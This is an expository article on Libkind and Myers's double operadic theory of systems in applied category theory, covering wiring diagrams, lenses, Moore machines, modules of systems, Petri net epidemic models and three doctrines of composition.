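# The double operadic theory of systems of Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers

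## Before 2025: wiring diagrams, process theories and Myers's first double categories

The double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) is a mathematical framework for building large systems from smaller ones and for comparing systems. Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers published it in May 2025. Both work in applied category theory, which uses the general algebra of composition from pure mathematics to study things like circuits, epidemic models and control systems.

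Scientists and engineers use the word "system" for automata, differential equations, electrical circuits, Markov decision processes (models of an agent whose actions have random results) and Petri nets (diagrams of populations or chemicals and the events that turn some into others). Each kind has its own rules for joining parts. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) ask what any definition of a system has to supply, without trying to settle what a system really is. Their answer is an interface through which the system interacts with everything else, ways of connecting interfaces, and maps that compare one system with another. Most of this already existed. Two schools of category theorists had worked out how systems compose, and Myers had earlier tried to include the maps.

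### Wiring diagrams as operations

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. Bracketing makes no difference when composing three or more arrows. Every object also has an arrow that does nothing when composed with others. Sets and functions are the standard example. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition.

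An operad is like a category whose arrows may have several inputs. It has a collection of types and, for each list of types s₁, …, sₙ and each type t, a collection of operations from that list to t. One can plug the output of one operation into an input of another when their types match. For example, plugging multiplication into the second input of addition gives the three-input operation a + (b × c).

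For systems, the types are interfaces and the operations are wiring diagrams. An undirected wiring diagram has inner boxes with ports, an outer box with ports, and junctions where ports meet. It is a cospan, meaning a pair of functions M → J ← N, where M is the set of all inner ports, N the set of outer ports and J the set of junctions. Suppose there are two inner boxes, with ports a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, and three junctions x, y, z. The first function sends a₁ to x, both a₂ and b₁ to y, and b₂ to z. The second sends the two outer ports to x and z. The diagram then shows two boxes in a row, joined to each other at y and to the outer box at x and z.

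An algebra for the operad gives this syntax a meaning. It assigns to each interface the set of systems with that interface, and to each diagram a function that takes one system per inner box and returns a composite system. If the two boxes hold a 2-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor, the function returns a two-terminal circuit with a resistance of 5 ohms. An algebra of springs would give the same diagram a different meaning. The composite also has two ports, so it can fill a box in another copy of the diagram to make a chain of three components.

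In a directed wiring diagram, each port is either an input or an output, and information flows from one to the other. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, filled the boxes of such diagrams with differential equations. Their example was the textbook problem of tanks connected by pipes, where a group of tanks at one level of detail is a single box at the next.

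Libkind, then at Stanford, worked in this operadic tradition. In *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, Libkind, Patterson and colleagues (2021) sorted the existing work by what a system is and by how systems compose, and treated both directed and undirected composition. In undirected composition, the parts affect each other only by acting on something they share, and they warned against reading this as directed composition that runs both ways. They also wrote software for both styles, and proved that Euler's method, which replaces a differential equation by small discrete steps, gives the same result for undirected wiring whether a modeller discretises the parts before or after connecting them. Results that derive facts about a whole from facts about its parts and their connections are called compositionality theorems, and in the operadic school they take the form of maps between algebras.

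### Systems as arrows

The other school treats the system itself as an arrow in a symmetric monoidal category, which is a category where objects and arrows can also be placed side by side. Baez (2025) describes the correspondence in *Double Categories of Open Systems*. Objects are interfaces, and an arrow F: x → y is a system with interface x on its left and y on its right. Composing F with G: y → z joins the two systems along y, and placing two systems side by side runs them in parallel without interaction. Libkind and Myers call such a category a process theory, after work from 1997 by Katis, Sabadini and Walters.

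Baez thinks that limiting each system to two ends is a minor restriction. We can place several interfaces side by side and treat them as one, and in categories with a suitable notion of duality, we can bend a wire from the left side to the right, which makes the division between the two sides a matter of convention. Physicists need that freedom because a physical system that affects another is generally affected in return.

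Libkind and Myers still object that systems in a process theory interact by composition in series, so the modeller tends to shape an interface with a particular neighbour in mind. Their example is an open Petri net from a paper by Baez and Jade Master, in which one place carries two labels, 4 and 5, so that it can join two places of the adjoining net. In the operadic style the place needs only one port, and the wiring diagram sends all three ports to one junction. The objection is fair as a point about modular design but weaker as one about expressive power, because Libkind and Myers also show how to repackage this sort of process theory in operadic form.

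### Where the maps go

Neither school, in its basic form, includes maps between systems. An operad algebra assigns a set of systems to each interface, and a set has no arrows between its elements. In a process theory, the systems are themselves the arrows, and there are no further arrows between them. Maps between systems can express much of what people want to know, such as that a coarse model abstracts a detailed one, that one system sits inside another, that a system follows a certain trajectory, or that it is stable.

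*Network Models* (2017), by John Baez, John Foley, Joe Moeller and Blake Pollard, offers a partial fix on the operadic side. Its algebras take values in categories, so there are maps between systems with the same interface. Katis, Sabadini and Walters had done something similar for processes using bicategories, which add arrows between arrows. Neither approach allows maps between systems with different interfaces. This rules out trajectories, for example, which are maps from a clock into a system, because the clock and the system rarely have the same interface.

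To vary the interface, one needs a double category, which has objects, two kinds of arrow (tight and loose), and squares. A square has loose arrows along its top and bottom and tight arrows down its sides, and it expresses a compatibility among the four. In one example, the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions and the loose arrows are relations. There is a square with relation R above, relation S below and functions f and g down the sides exactly when "x is R-related to y" implies "f(x) is S-related to g(y)". When R and S are both ≤ on the integers, there is a square if f and g both double their input, since x ≤ y implies 2x ≤ 2y. There is no square if they both send x to x², because −2 ≤ 1 but 4 > 1. Squares can be pasted together sideways and downwards, and the order of pasting does not matter.

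Tight arrows compose strictly, so (fg)h equals f(gh). Loose arrows need only satisfy this up to isomorphism, which here means a reversible renaming. Circuits show why the looser rule is useful. To glue two circuits, one pools their nodes, tags them so that two nodes with the same name stay distinct, and merges the ones that touch. Gluing A to B and then adding C produces different tags than gluing B to C first, so the results have different sets of nodes even though they are essentially the same circuit. One could choose tagging conventions that make the results equal, or declare isomorphic circuits equal, but Baez points out that the second option makes it impossible to point to a particular node. He prefers to accept associativity up to isomorphism and make the circuits loose arrows. Maps of interfaces are then the tight arrows, and maps of circuits are the squares.

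Kenny Courser developed this approach in a thesis that Baez (2020) introduced in *Open Systems*, a post on a group blog. According to Baez's later account, Courser wanted symmetric monoidal bicategories, found their laws exhausting to check directly, and saw that a theorem of Michael Shulman offered a shortcut through double categories. It became clear only later that the double category was closer to what everyone wanted, since its squares relate systems with different interfaces.

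| Approach | What a system is | Maps between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Operad algebras with values in sets | an element of the set attached to its interface | none |
| Operad algebras with values in categories | an object of the category attached to its interface | only between systems with the same interface |
| Process theories | an arrow from input to output | none |
| Bicategories of processes | an arrow from input to output | only between systems with the same interfaces |
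| Courser's double categories | a loose arrow from input to output | between systems with different interfaces |

The table leaves out Lerman and Spivak's *An algebra of open continuous time dynamical systems and networks* (2016), which had already used one double category to combine interconnection with maps between systems that have different interfaces, though only for differential equations. Lerman and Spivak wanted maps because a map from a point into a closed system is an equilibrium, and a map from a circle is a periodic orbit. Such maps are hard to find for a large network, but the paper's main theorem lets one look for them part by part. If suitable maps relate the parts of two networks, and the two wirings are compatible with those maps, then the networks are related as well.

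### Moore machines and lenses

Myers's work starts from directed composition, and two definitions carry it. A Moore machine with inputs I and outputs O has a set S of states and two functions:

readout r: S → O

update u: S × I → S

The output depends only on the state, so a machine's output is available before its next input arrives. Machines can therefore be connected in a feedback loop without creating a circular definition.

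A lens from an inner interface (I, O) to an outer interface (I′, O′) is also a pair of functions:

f: O → O′

f♯: O × I′ → I

The function f sends the inner outputs outward. The function f♯ works out the inner inputs from the outer input and the current inner outputs. Applied to a Moore machine, the lens keeps the states and changes the rest:

r′(s) = f(r(s))

u′(s, i′) = u(s, f♯(r(s), i′))

A Moore machine is itself a lens from (S, S) to (I, O), with the readout as the forward part and the update as the backward part. Wiring up a machine then means composing two lenses.

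Libkind and Myers illustrate this with counters. A mod-2 counter has states 0 and 1, outputs its state, and adds its input to the state modulo 2. Suppose two counters with states (s₁, s₂) sit side by side and the first feeds the second. The first counter receives the outside input a, and the second receives the first one's output. So f♯((s₁, s₂), a) = (a, s₁), and the composite moves from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁ + a, s₂ + s₁), modulo 2. The forward function f swaps the two outputs so that the pair can be read as an ordinary binary numeral.

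| State (s₁, s₂) | Next state, input 1 | Next state, input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the input held at 1, the states run (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and back to (0,0), and the outputs are 00, 01, 10, 11. Libkind and Myers call the composite a mod-4 counter, but this is right only while the input stays at 1. On input 0, a real counter should keep its state. This one moves from (1,0) to (1,1) and back, because the second counter receives the first one's state even when there is nothing to carry.

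Sending the second counter the product a × s₁ instead of s₁ fixes the problem. The result is still a lens, but it is no longer a wiring diagram, because wires can only copy, drop and rearrange values, not multiply them. Lenses are the larger class, and in 2025 Libkind and Myers gave a general method for restricting such a class to the wiring diagrams it contains.

### Charts, squares and matrix arithmetic

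In *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2020, published in conference proceedings in 2021), Myers generalised the Moore machine by replacing "next state" with "possible change", and defined maps between the resulting systems. Each space S of states comes with a bundle TS of the changes possible in each state, and the update function turns an input into one of those changes. For an automaton, a change is the next state; for a Markov decision process, a probability distribution over next states; and for a differential equation, a tangent vector, which gives a direction and speed of motion.

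Myers's worked example is a predator–prey model. Rabbits follow dr/dt = αr − βr and foxes follow df/dt = γf − δf, where the Greek letters are inputs. A lens then sets the rate β at which foxes eat rabbits to c·f, and the foxes' breeding rate γ to d·r, for constants c and d. The result is the Lotka–Volterra equations, dr/dt = αr − c·f·r and df/dt = d·r·f − δf. The lens contains the whole interaction between the two species, and the two component models don't change.

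For maps, Myers pairs lenses with a second kind of arrow between interfaces, which later work calls a chart. A chart from (I, O) to (I′, O′) consists of g: O → O′ and g♯: O × I → I′. Unlike a lens, it sends inputs forward as well as outputs. A map of Moore machines along a chart is a function φ from the states of one machine to the states of the other that agrees with both readout and update:

r′(φ(s)) = g(r(s))

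φ(u(s, i)) = u′(φ(s), g♯(r(s), i))

The first machine can be a clock, whose states are the whole numbers, whose single input advances the state by 1 and whose output is the time. A map from the clock to a mod-2 counter is then a trajectory, which is a sequence of the counter's states, one for each time, that follows the counter's rule. The chart gives the inputs and outputs at each time. If the first machine instead has only one state, one input and one output, a map from it picks out a steady state, meaning a state s and an input i with u(s, i) = s.

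Lenses and charts are the two kinds of arrow in Myers's double category of interfaces, and squares make them compatible. Put a chart (g, g♯) along the top and a chart (h, h♯) along the bottom, with lenses (f, f♯) on the left and (k, k♯) on the right. A square exists when, for every inner output o and outer input i on the left:

k(g(o)) = h(f(o))

g♯(o, f♯(o, i)) = k♯(g(o), h♯(f(o), i))

The square exists when translating and then wiring gives the same result as wiring and then translating, for both outputs and inputs. A map between two component systems along the top chart then becomes a map between the two composites along the bottom chart.

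Myers's main theorem draws the consequence that steady states, periodic orbits and trajectories of composite systems all combine by the rules of matrix multiplication. David Spivak had found this for steady states in 2015. The two counters are a small enough case to check by hand. List a counter's steady states in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each output. On input 0 both states stay put, so the row is (1, 1). On input 1 neither does, so the row is (0, 0). Feeding the first counter into the second, and keeping only the second one's output, multiplies this matrix by itself:

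(1 1; 0 0) × (1 1; 0 0) = (1 1; 0 0)

The composite should therefore have two steady states on input 0, one with output 0 and one with output 1, and none on input 1. This matches the transition table, where (0,0) and (0,1) are unchanged by input 0 and every state is changed by input 1. Multiplying small matrices saves no work for two counters, but it takes considerably less work than searching every joint state in a network with thousands of parts.

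Myers expanded the paper into a manuscript, which Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* page describes as an open-access book. The manuscript starts with deterministic machines, then covers non-deterministic ones, and treats Euler's method as a passage from one theory of systems to another.

### Gaps that the authors later named

The counters and the predator–prey model both began by combining two systems side by side into one, so that a lens could act on them together. The 2021 theory did not formally include this parallel product. Myers took the product by hand and explained in a footnote that the whole construction would carry over to a version that included it, which he had no space to develop. Without the product, a lens acts on one system at a time, so the theory lacks the operations with several inputs and one output that characterize an operad. In 2025 Libkind and Myers wrote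 that they "finally" add the parallel product.

The 2021 definition was also limited in scope. It covers every system of Moore type, but not Petri nets and circuits, which compose by gluing and have no update function that responds to an input. By September 2024, people around the Topos Institute were describing a wider theory. *Stateful Lenses* (Lynch 2024), an abstract for a talk on work begun with Spivak, presents double categorical systems theory as covering both systems that share resources through undirected diagrams and Moore machines composed through directed ones. The abstract also proposes a single double category that contains both, which Lynch asked readers to take as a well-motivated conjecture. The module of systems, which Libkind and Myers defined in a paper published in May 2025, covers both styles too.

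The last fault is technical and took longest to diagnose. Myers had put the interactions in the tight direction, where composition must be strictly associative, but treated them as spans in the examples. A span from A to B is a set X with one function to A and one to B, which is a cospan with its arrows reversed. To compose it with a span Y from B to C, one takes the pairs (x, y) in which x and y map to the same element of B. Composing three spans gives elements of the form ((x, y), z) in one order and (x, (y, z)) in the other. The two resulting sets hold the same information but are not equal, so composition is not strictly associative and spans belong in the loose direction. In *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) write that "clearly, the second author", Myers, "should have used twisted double functors", which exchange the tight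 and loose directions.

The mistake does not affect the calculations above for the counters and the foxes, because lenses written as pairs of functions do compose strictly. Systems that compose by gluing, such as circuits and Petri nets, do not, so the theory needed a sound treatment of loose composition to include them. Lambert and colleagues credit Libkind and Myers with solving the strictness problem in 2025 in a different way, by keeping the interactions loose from the start.

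## May 2025: one definition for systems, interactions and maps

Libkind and Myers define a systems theory, rather than a system, as a way of answering six questions. Each question already has an answer for the Moore machines of the last section.

| Question | Answer for Moore machines |
|---|---|
| What is a system? | A set of states with an update and a readout |
| What is its interface? | A set of inputs and a set of outputs |
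| What connects interfaces? | A lens |
| How do systems compose along a connection? | The machine is itself a lens, so one composes the two lenses |
| What is a map between systems, and what is the matching map between interfaces? | A function on states that agrees with update and readout, along a chart |
| When do maps compose along the same connections as the systems? | When the lenses and charts form a square |

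Other theories can define systems, interactions and maps quite differently. For example, a system may have no states and be only a diagram of how some parts fit together. The central definition of the 2025 paper, the module of systems, fixes the form of these definitions but leaves their content open.

### The five parts of the definition

A module of systems consists of:

1. A double category for everything that concerns interfaces. Its objects are interfaces, its tight arrows are interface maps, its loose arrows are interactions and its squares are interaction maps.
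2. An ordinary category whose objects are systems and whose arrows are system maps.
3. A functor from systems to interfaces. It gives every system an interface, and every system map an interface map that runs between the two systems' interfaces.
4. An action of interactions on systems. An interaction from interface A to interface B turns any system with interface A into a system with interface B. Interaction maps act on system maps in the same way.
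5. A parallel product, which places two systems side by side without letting them interact. It applies to interfaces, interactions and all the maps as well.

Myers's 2021 construction lacked the parallel product, which combines two systems into a single system that has both sets of ports. To fill a wiring diagram that has two boxes, one first combines the two systems this way and then lets the diagram act on the result.

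This structure is called a symmetric monoidal loose right module, a name that is easiest to read backwards. "Module" comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by scaling them. Scaling by 3 and then by 2 is the same as scaling by 6, and likewise acting on a system with two interactions in turn is the same as acting with their composite. "Right" means that interactions act only from the right, so a diagram read from left to right has the system first and the interaction after it. "Loose" means that the interactions are loose arrows, so the rule for composites holds up to isomorphism, as gluing requires. "Symmetric monoidal" refers to the parallel product, whose order and grouping don't matter up to isomorphism.

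That name lacks the word "operadic" because the modules are used in place of algebras of double operads. According to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), Myers had wanted a good definition of a double operad for years.

### Labels instead of axioms

The fourth part of the definition, written out in full, needs an isomorphism for each way of regrouping interactions and conditions that make these isomorphisms agree. Libkind and Myers avoid listing all of these by using a labelling device they adapted from the mathematician André Joyal.

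Joyal's version uses ordinary categories. For example, the integers and the real numbers can form one category as two separate collections. There is an arrow between two integers, or between two reals, whenever the first is less than or equal to the second. There is also an arrow from an integer n to a real x whenever n ≤ x, but there are none from reals to integers. Every integer is labelled 0 and every real is labelled 1. Joyal called such a labelling a barrel. The arrow from the integer 3 to the real 3.5 crosses from label 0 to label 1. Following it with the arrow from 3.5 to 4.2 gives another crossing arrow, from 3 to 4.2. The reals therefore act on the crossing arrows from the right, and the integers act from the left. These actions are automatically associative because composition in a category is associative.

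The double barrel is the same thing for double categories. Its labels come from a tiny double category called the walking loose arrow, which has two objects, one loose arrow from the first to the second, and otherwise only identities. Libkind and Myers rename its elements:

- The first object is an unnamed dot, which is there only because an arrow has to start somewhere.
- The second object is "interface".
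- The loose arrow from the dot to "interface" is "system", and its identity square is "system map".
- The identities on "interface" are "interaction" (loose), "interface map" (tight) and "interaction map" (the square).

A module of systems is then a large double category in which every element has one of these labels, and the label of a composite is the composite of the labels. The axioms follow from this rule. "Interaction" is an identity, so "system" followed by "interaction" is "system", and therefore composing a system with an interaction gives a system. Likewise, composing a system map with an interaction map gives a system map.

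One could instead have used a tiny double category with a tight arrow. In *A double barreled approach to composing dynamical systems and their morphisms*, Myers and Libkind point out that this choice leads to a kind of bimodule that Robert Paré had already studied. They chose the loose arrow because their systems had to compose in the loose direction.

The May 2025 paper only sketched why the short definition agrees with the long one. Brown, Carlson and colleagues (2025), with Libkind and Myers among the co-authors, gave the proof that October in *Comparing loose bimodules and double barrels using pseudo-models of enhanced sketches*. Lambert and colleagues restate the short definition in 2026 and add that the labelling is always strict, because the walking loose arrow has no non-trivial squares that could serve as isomorphisms.

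### Two Petri nets make an epidemic model

Libkind and Myers work through the definition for Petri nets. A Petri net has a finite set of species, a finite set of transitions, and two functions that give each transition a source and a target. Sources and targets are multisets of species, so a species may occur more than once in each. For example, infection is a transition with source {S, I} and target {I, I}, in which a susceptible person (S) and an infected person (I) become two infected people. Recovery has source {I} and target {R}.

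An open Petri net also has an interface, which is a finite set of ports, and a function that sends each port to the species it exposes. The infection net has ports 1 and 2, which expose S and I, and the recovery net has ports 3 and 4, which expose I and R. Their parallel product is one net with four ports, two transitions and four species: S, I, a second copy of I called I′, and R. It is not yet a useful model, because the first transition puts newly infected people in I, while the second cures only people in I′.

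The undirected wiring diagram that repairs this has three junctions x, y and z. It sends port 1 to x, ports 2 and 3 to y, and port 4 to z. It has three outer ports, one for each junction.

For the general formula, let L turn a finite set into the Petri net that has those elements as species and no transitions. An open net with port set i is then a map from L(i) to a net s. Take a second net s′ with port set i′, and a diagram i + i′ → m ← j, where m is the set of junctions and j the set of outer ports. The composite net is

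L(m) +_{L(i) + L(i′)} (s + s′)

A plain plus sign means disjoint union. The subscript specifies what to merge afterwards. For each inner port, we merge the junction to which the diagram sends the port with the species that the port exposes. Category theorists call the result a pushout. Each outer port in j then exposes the species its junction has become.

In the epidemic, L(m) contributes the species x, y and z, and the two nets contribute S, I, I′ and R. The four inner ports merge x with S, y with I, y with I′, and z with R, which reduces the seven species to three. Ports and junctions have no transitions, so gluing doesn't change infection and recovery, except that both now involve the same I. This gives the SIR model, the standard model of a disease that confers immunity.

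Composing the same two nets with a different diagram gives a different disease model. If the diagram has only two junctions, x and y, and connects ports 1 and 4 to x and ports 2 and 3 to y, then recovered people rejoin the susceptible population and the composite is the SIS model.

### Abstraction, embedding and trajectory

A map of open Petri nets consists of a function on species, a function on transitions and a function on ports. These functions must send the source and target of each transition to the source and target of its image. If a port exposes a species, the image of the port must expose the image of the species.

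A map from SIR to SIS sends both S and R to S, and I to I. It sends recovery in the first model, from I to R, to recovery in the second, from I to S. On interfaces, it sends the first and third ports to the first port and the second to the second. Libkind and Myers describe this as an abstraction that drops the distinction between susceptible and recovered people while keeping the overall dynamics. This slightly overstates what is kept, because the map guarantees only that every sequence of events in the SIR model remains possible after translation, and the SIS model allows more. With one infected and one recovered person, SIR permits only a recovery. The translated population has one infected and one susceptible person, so a new infection is possible, and the disease can keep spreading indefinitely.

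Their second example is an embedding. The SIRD model adds a species D and a transition from I to D for death. SIR maps into it by sending each species and transition to the one with the same name, so the larger model contains the smaller one unchanged. There is also an abstraction from SIRD to SIR, which sends D to R and death to recovery. This abstraction suits a modeller interested only in who can still spread the disease.

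The third example is a trajectory, which for Moore machines is a map from a clock. Libkind and Myers use a clock called the timeline machine, whose states are the integers. They fix an interface map whose input is always 1 and whose output is 0 at even times and 1 at odd times, then look for system maps along it.

A mod-2 counter that outputs its state has exactly one sequence of states that gives the required outputs, because the outputs are the states. A counter that runs through the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 but outputs only their parity has two. Its output at time 0 is 0, so its state at that time is either 0 or 2. The update rule then determines all the other states, and both choices give the required outputs.

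| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States, starting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| States, starting from 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Two trajectories therefore produce the same behaviour at the interface, and an observer who sees only the interface cannot tell them apart. Other behaviours have no trajectory; for example, this counter cannot keep its output at 0 while its input is 1. In general, the system maps along a given interface map are all the ways the machine can produce that behaviour. This is why it matters that the definition keeps track of the interface map under each system map.

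### Maps of composites

The sixth question is when maps between components combine into a map between the composites. In a module of systems, they do whenever there is an interaction map (a square) between the two wirings. For undirected wiring diagrams, such a square is a function from the first diagram's junctions to the second's that agrees with the maps on inner and outer ports.

The abstraction from SIR to SIS arises in this way. Both models have the same two components, and the map on each component is the identity. The function on junctions sends x and z to x, and y to y. This function agrees with the ports, so applying the square to the two identity maps gives the map from SIR to SIS that merges R into S, without the need to construct it by inspecting the whole model.

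Libkind and Myers illustrate the rule by including a three-junction diagram in a four-junction one. The embedding of SIR in SIRD fits this pattern. It keeps the infection net, includes the recovery net in a larger net that has both recovery and death, and adds a fourth junction for D.

A square exists only if the second diagram joins everything that the first joins. Suppose the first diagram joins the two copies of I at junction y, but the second keeps them apart, at junctions y and y′. The identity maps on the components still exist, but the function on junctions would have to send y to both y and y′, which is impossible.

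### The argument with Courser's approach

Courser's double categories also contain maps between systems with different interfaces, so the disagreement is about composition. In his construction, an open Petri net with left port set a and right port set b is a structured cospan, L(a) → s ← L(b), which is a loose arrow from a to b. Two such nets can be placed side by side, but they can interact only when the right port set of one is the left port set of the other.

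In the epidemic example, infection becomes an arrow from {S} to {I} and recovery an arrow from {I} to {R}. Their composite runs from {S} to {R}, so I is no longer on the boundary. A modeller who later wants to add hospital admissions needs access to I, and so should have listed it twice on the boundary of the infection net, on the right for recovery and on the left for later connections. Libkind and Myers make this kind of objection to the twice-labelled place in Baez and Master's net, since the designer of a component must know in advance what it will connect to.

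In a module of systems, the infection net has one port for I, however the net is used later. The diagram sends that port to y and exposes y again through an outer port. Changing a system's boundary also counts as an interaction, given by a diagram with exactly one inner port at each junction. Such a diagram only relabels, repeats or hides ports, without gluing any together. Libkind and Myers add that two outer ports could be forbidden from sharing a junction without losing any way of composing systems, since all the gluing happens on the inner side.

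Baez grants that operads allow more general patterns than joining systems end to end, but the process view has other advantages. It suits engineered systems with a definite input and output, and it keeps systems and wires in one structure, where wires that bend, split and join are loose arrows like any others. Baez shows that these wires obey laws that also describe spacetime in topological quantum field theory. For example, when three wires join into one, it makes no difference which two join first. Because every arrow has two ends, a half-built model is the same kind of thing as a finished one, whereas a module, as described so far, does not include a diagram with one box full and one box empty, which is neither a system nor pure wiring.

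Libkind and Myers recover this by enlarging the class of interactions. For example, we can put the infection net in the first box of the SIR diagram and the trivial system, which has its two ports as species and no transitions, in the second. The composite has species S, I and R and the infection transition, and the ports of the second box still lead to I and R. Viewed as a cospan from those two ports to the three outer ports, the composite is an interaction that connects any two-port net to an infection. Applying it to the recovery net gives SIR, and applying it to a net that turns I into D gives a model in which everyone who falls ill dies.

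Libkind and Myers credit the idea to Katis, Sabadini and Walters, and it makes the two approaches closer than the objection implies. Structured cospans reappear as interactions that have some content of their own. But such interactions no longer separate the wiring from the things it connects, and that separation was the reason for preferring modules. A modeller can still design components with plain wiring diagrams and use the larger class of interactions when part of a model is already in place.

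## May 2025: deriving each style of composition from simpler data

The definition of a module of systems is short, but showing that a particular kind of system satisfies it requires describing every interaction, map and square, then checking that they compose properly and fit with the parallel product. Libkind and Myers use doctrines to avoid repeating this for each kind of system. A doctrine is a uniform recipe that turns simple mathematical data into a module of systems.

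Similarly, the same rule defines matrix multiplication over any number system that has addition and multiplication, and a single proof shows that it is associative in every case. Replacing integers by their remainders modulo 2 preserves sums and products, so multiplying two integer matrices and then reducing the result gives the same answer as reducing the matrices and then multiplying them. In a doctrine, a suitable map between two sets of data likewise gives a map between the two modules that respects composition.

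Formally, a doctrine specifies the data for a whole theory of systems and the part of it that concerns interactions, with a construction for each. The two constructions must agree about the interactions. They must also preserve products, which supplies the parallel product. Libkind and Myers ask for no more than this because they want an organizing principle rather than a new object of study. They describe three main doctrines.

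| Doctrine | Data | How systems combine | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port-plugging | objects with a way to glue them | gluing exposed parts | Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams, circuits |
| Variable sharing | objects with a way to match them | equating exposed variables | Willems's control theory, Lagrangian mechanics |
| Generalized Moore machines | spaces and the changes possible in them | feeding outputs into inputs | automata, Markov decision processes, differential equations |

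### Port-plugging

The data for port-plugging is a category with finite colimits. Such a category has pushouts, which are used for gluing, and an initial object, which has exactly one arrow to every object. In the category of sets, the initial object is the empty set ∅.

A system with interface p is a cospan ∅ → x ← p. The arrow from ∅ carries no information, so the system is essentially an arrow p → x that shows which parts of x the ports expose. An interaction is a cospan p → m ← q, which acts on the system by gluing x to m along p. The Petri nets of the last section are one example.

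Circuit diagrams, which are graphs whose edges carry labels such as resistances, also compose by gluing. Merging the 2-ohm and 3-ohm resistors from the first section at both ends, rather than at one end, puts them in parallel, with a total resistance of 1.2 ohms. The composite is only a diagram with two edges, and calculating its resistance is a separate step. Stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities that accumulate and the flows that change them, compose the same way.

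Gluing alone doesn't determine what happens to numbers attached to the merged parts. In *Foam diagrams*, Myers (2023) considers graphs with a weight at each node. If gluing would merge a node of weight 2 with one of weight 3, a modeller could forbid the merger or add the weights to get 5. Foam diagrams attach a rule of this kind to every junction. If the nodes contain Moore machines instead of numbers, the rule is itself a wiring diagram.

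Differential equations that share a variable need such a rule too, and Libkind and colleagues add the rates of change. In their example, a land ecosystem and a river ecosystem share a hawk population, which changes at the sum of the two rates. In discrete time they add the changes, not the new values. If there are 100 hawks, and the land model predicts 110 while the river model predicts 95, the composite model predicts 100 + 10 − 5 = 105.

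### Variable sharing

Reversing all the arrows gives the second doctrine. Its data is a category with finite limits, which has pullbacks in place of pushouts and a terminal object in place of an initial one. Every object has exactly one arrow to the terminal object, written 1. Among sets, 1 is a set with one element. A system with interface v is a span 1 ← b → v. We can think of b as the set of the system's possible behaviours, and the arrow b → v as giving the values of the exposed variables in each behaviour. We connect two systems by taking the pullback, which consists of the pairs of behaviours that agree on the shared variables.

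Jan Willems's behavioural approach to control theory describes systems in this way, without dividing their variables into inputs and outputs. For example, the behaviours of a 2-ohm resistor are the pairs of voltage V and current I with V = 2I. Those of a 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 3 ohms are the pairs with V = 10 − 3I. When they are connected, they share both variables, and neither component sets the current or voltage for the other. The only pair that satisfies both equations is I = 2 and V = 4.

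Behaviours usually extend over time. *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (Spivak, Vasilakopoulou and Schultz, 2016) describes them with sheaves, which record the behaviours possible over each stretch of time and how they restrict to shorter stretches. Libkind and Myers place this work in the variable sharing doctrine.

For Lagrangian mechanics, the objects are spaces of positions and momenta with the geometric structure that Hamilton's equations of motion use. The spans between these spaces must respect that structure, and those of the right dimension are the Lagrangian correspondences of classical mechanics. One of these relates a frictionless pendulum's position and momentum now to its position and momentum a second later. The doctrine also allows spans of other dimensions, so it covers more than the physical examples.

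Logical conditions can also be systems in the doctrine. If one system is the condition x < y and another is y < z, sharing y gives x < y < z. The outer ports determine whether y remains visible.

Spans start from the terminal object and cospans from the initial one, as the symbols 1 and 0 in Lemma 6.5 of Libkind and Myers indicate, but the lemma's wording swaps "terminal" and "initial". Taken literally, the wording would mean that no system in the doctrine of variable sharing for sets has any behaviour. A span from the empty set with apex b needs a function b → ∅, which exists only if b is empty.

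### Generalized Moore machines

The data for the third doctrine is a tangency, which consists of:

- a category of spaces;
- for each space, a category of bundles over it, which one can pull back along maps of spaces;
- for each space S, a chosen bundle TS of possible changes.

Myers had called this data a "dynamical system doctrine" in 2020. Libkind and Myers renamed it because they needed the word "doctrine" for the general recipe.

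A bundle over a space is a family of sets or spaces, one for each point. Bundles allow the available inputs to depend on the current output. For example, a door might have the outputs "open" and "closed", with the input "push" available when it is open, and "pull" and "turn key" when it is closed. Its states are open, shut and locked. Pulling the bundle of inputs back along the readout, which maps each state to its output, gives each state the inputs available for that output. Shut and locked therefore have the same two inputs, because both have the output "closed".

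In a generalized Moore machine, unlike an ordinary one, the inputs form a bundle over the outputs, and the update gives one of the changes that TS allows in the current state. Machines still compose by lenses. Different definitions of a change give different kinds of system.

| What a change is | Example of an update at 20 °C | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| A next state | 19 °C | Deterministic Moore machine |
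| A set of next states | 18 °C or 19 °C | Nondeterministic Moore machine |
| A probability distribution over next states | 18 °C with probability 0.2, 19 °C with probability 0.8 | Partially observable Markov decision process |
| A tangent vector | Falling by 1 °C per minute | Differential equation |

In a partially observable Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions without seeing the full state. The actions are the machine's inputs and the observations are its outputs. In this version only the update is random, so any sensor noise has to be part of the state. Pairing each distribution with a number adds rewards.

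The parallel product also needs a rule for combining changes. Two next states form a pair, and two sets of next states give the set of all pairs. For probability distributions, the natural rule multiplies the probabilities, which treats the random updates of separate machines as independent. If one machine keeps working with probability 0.9 and another with 0.8, both keep working with probability 0.72.

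### Wiring diagrams as free interactions

The first and third doctrines, as described so far, allow interactions that do much more than connect things. In the port-plugging doctrine for Petri nets, an interaction is any cospan of Petri nets. It can glue two nets along whole transitions and can contain transitions of its own, so "connecting" two disease models might add a new route of infection. Lenses can apply any function to the values that pass between machines. If interactions can add behaviour of their own, we can't explain a composite's behaviour by looking only at its components.

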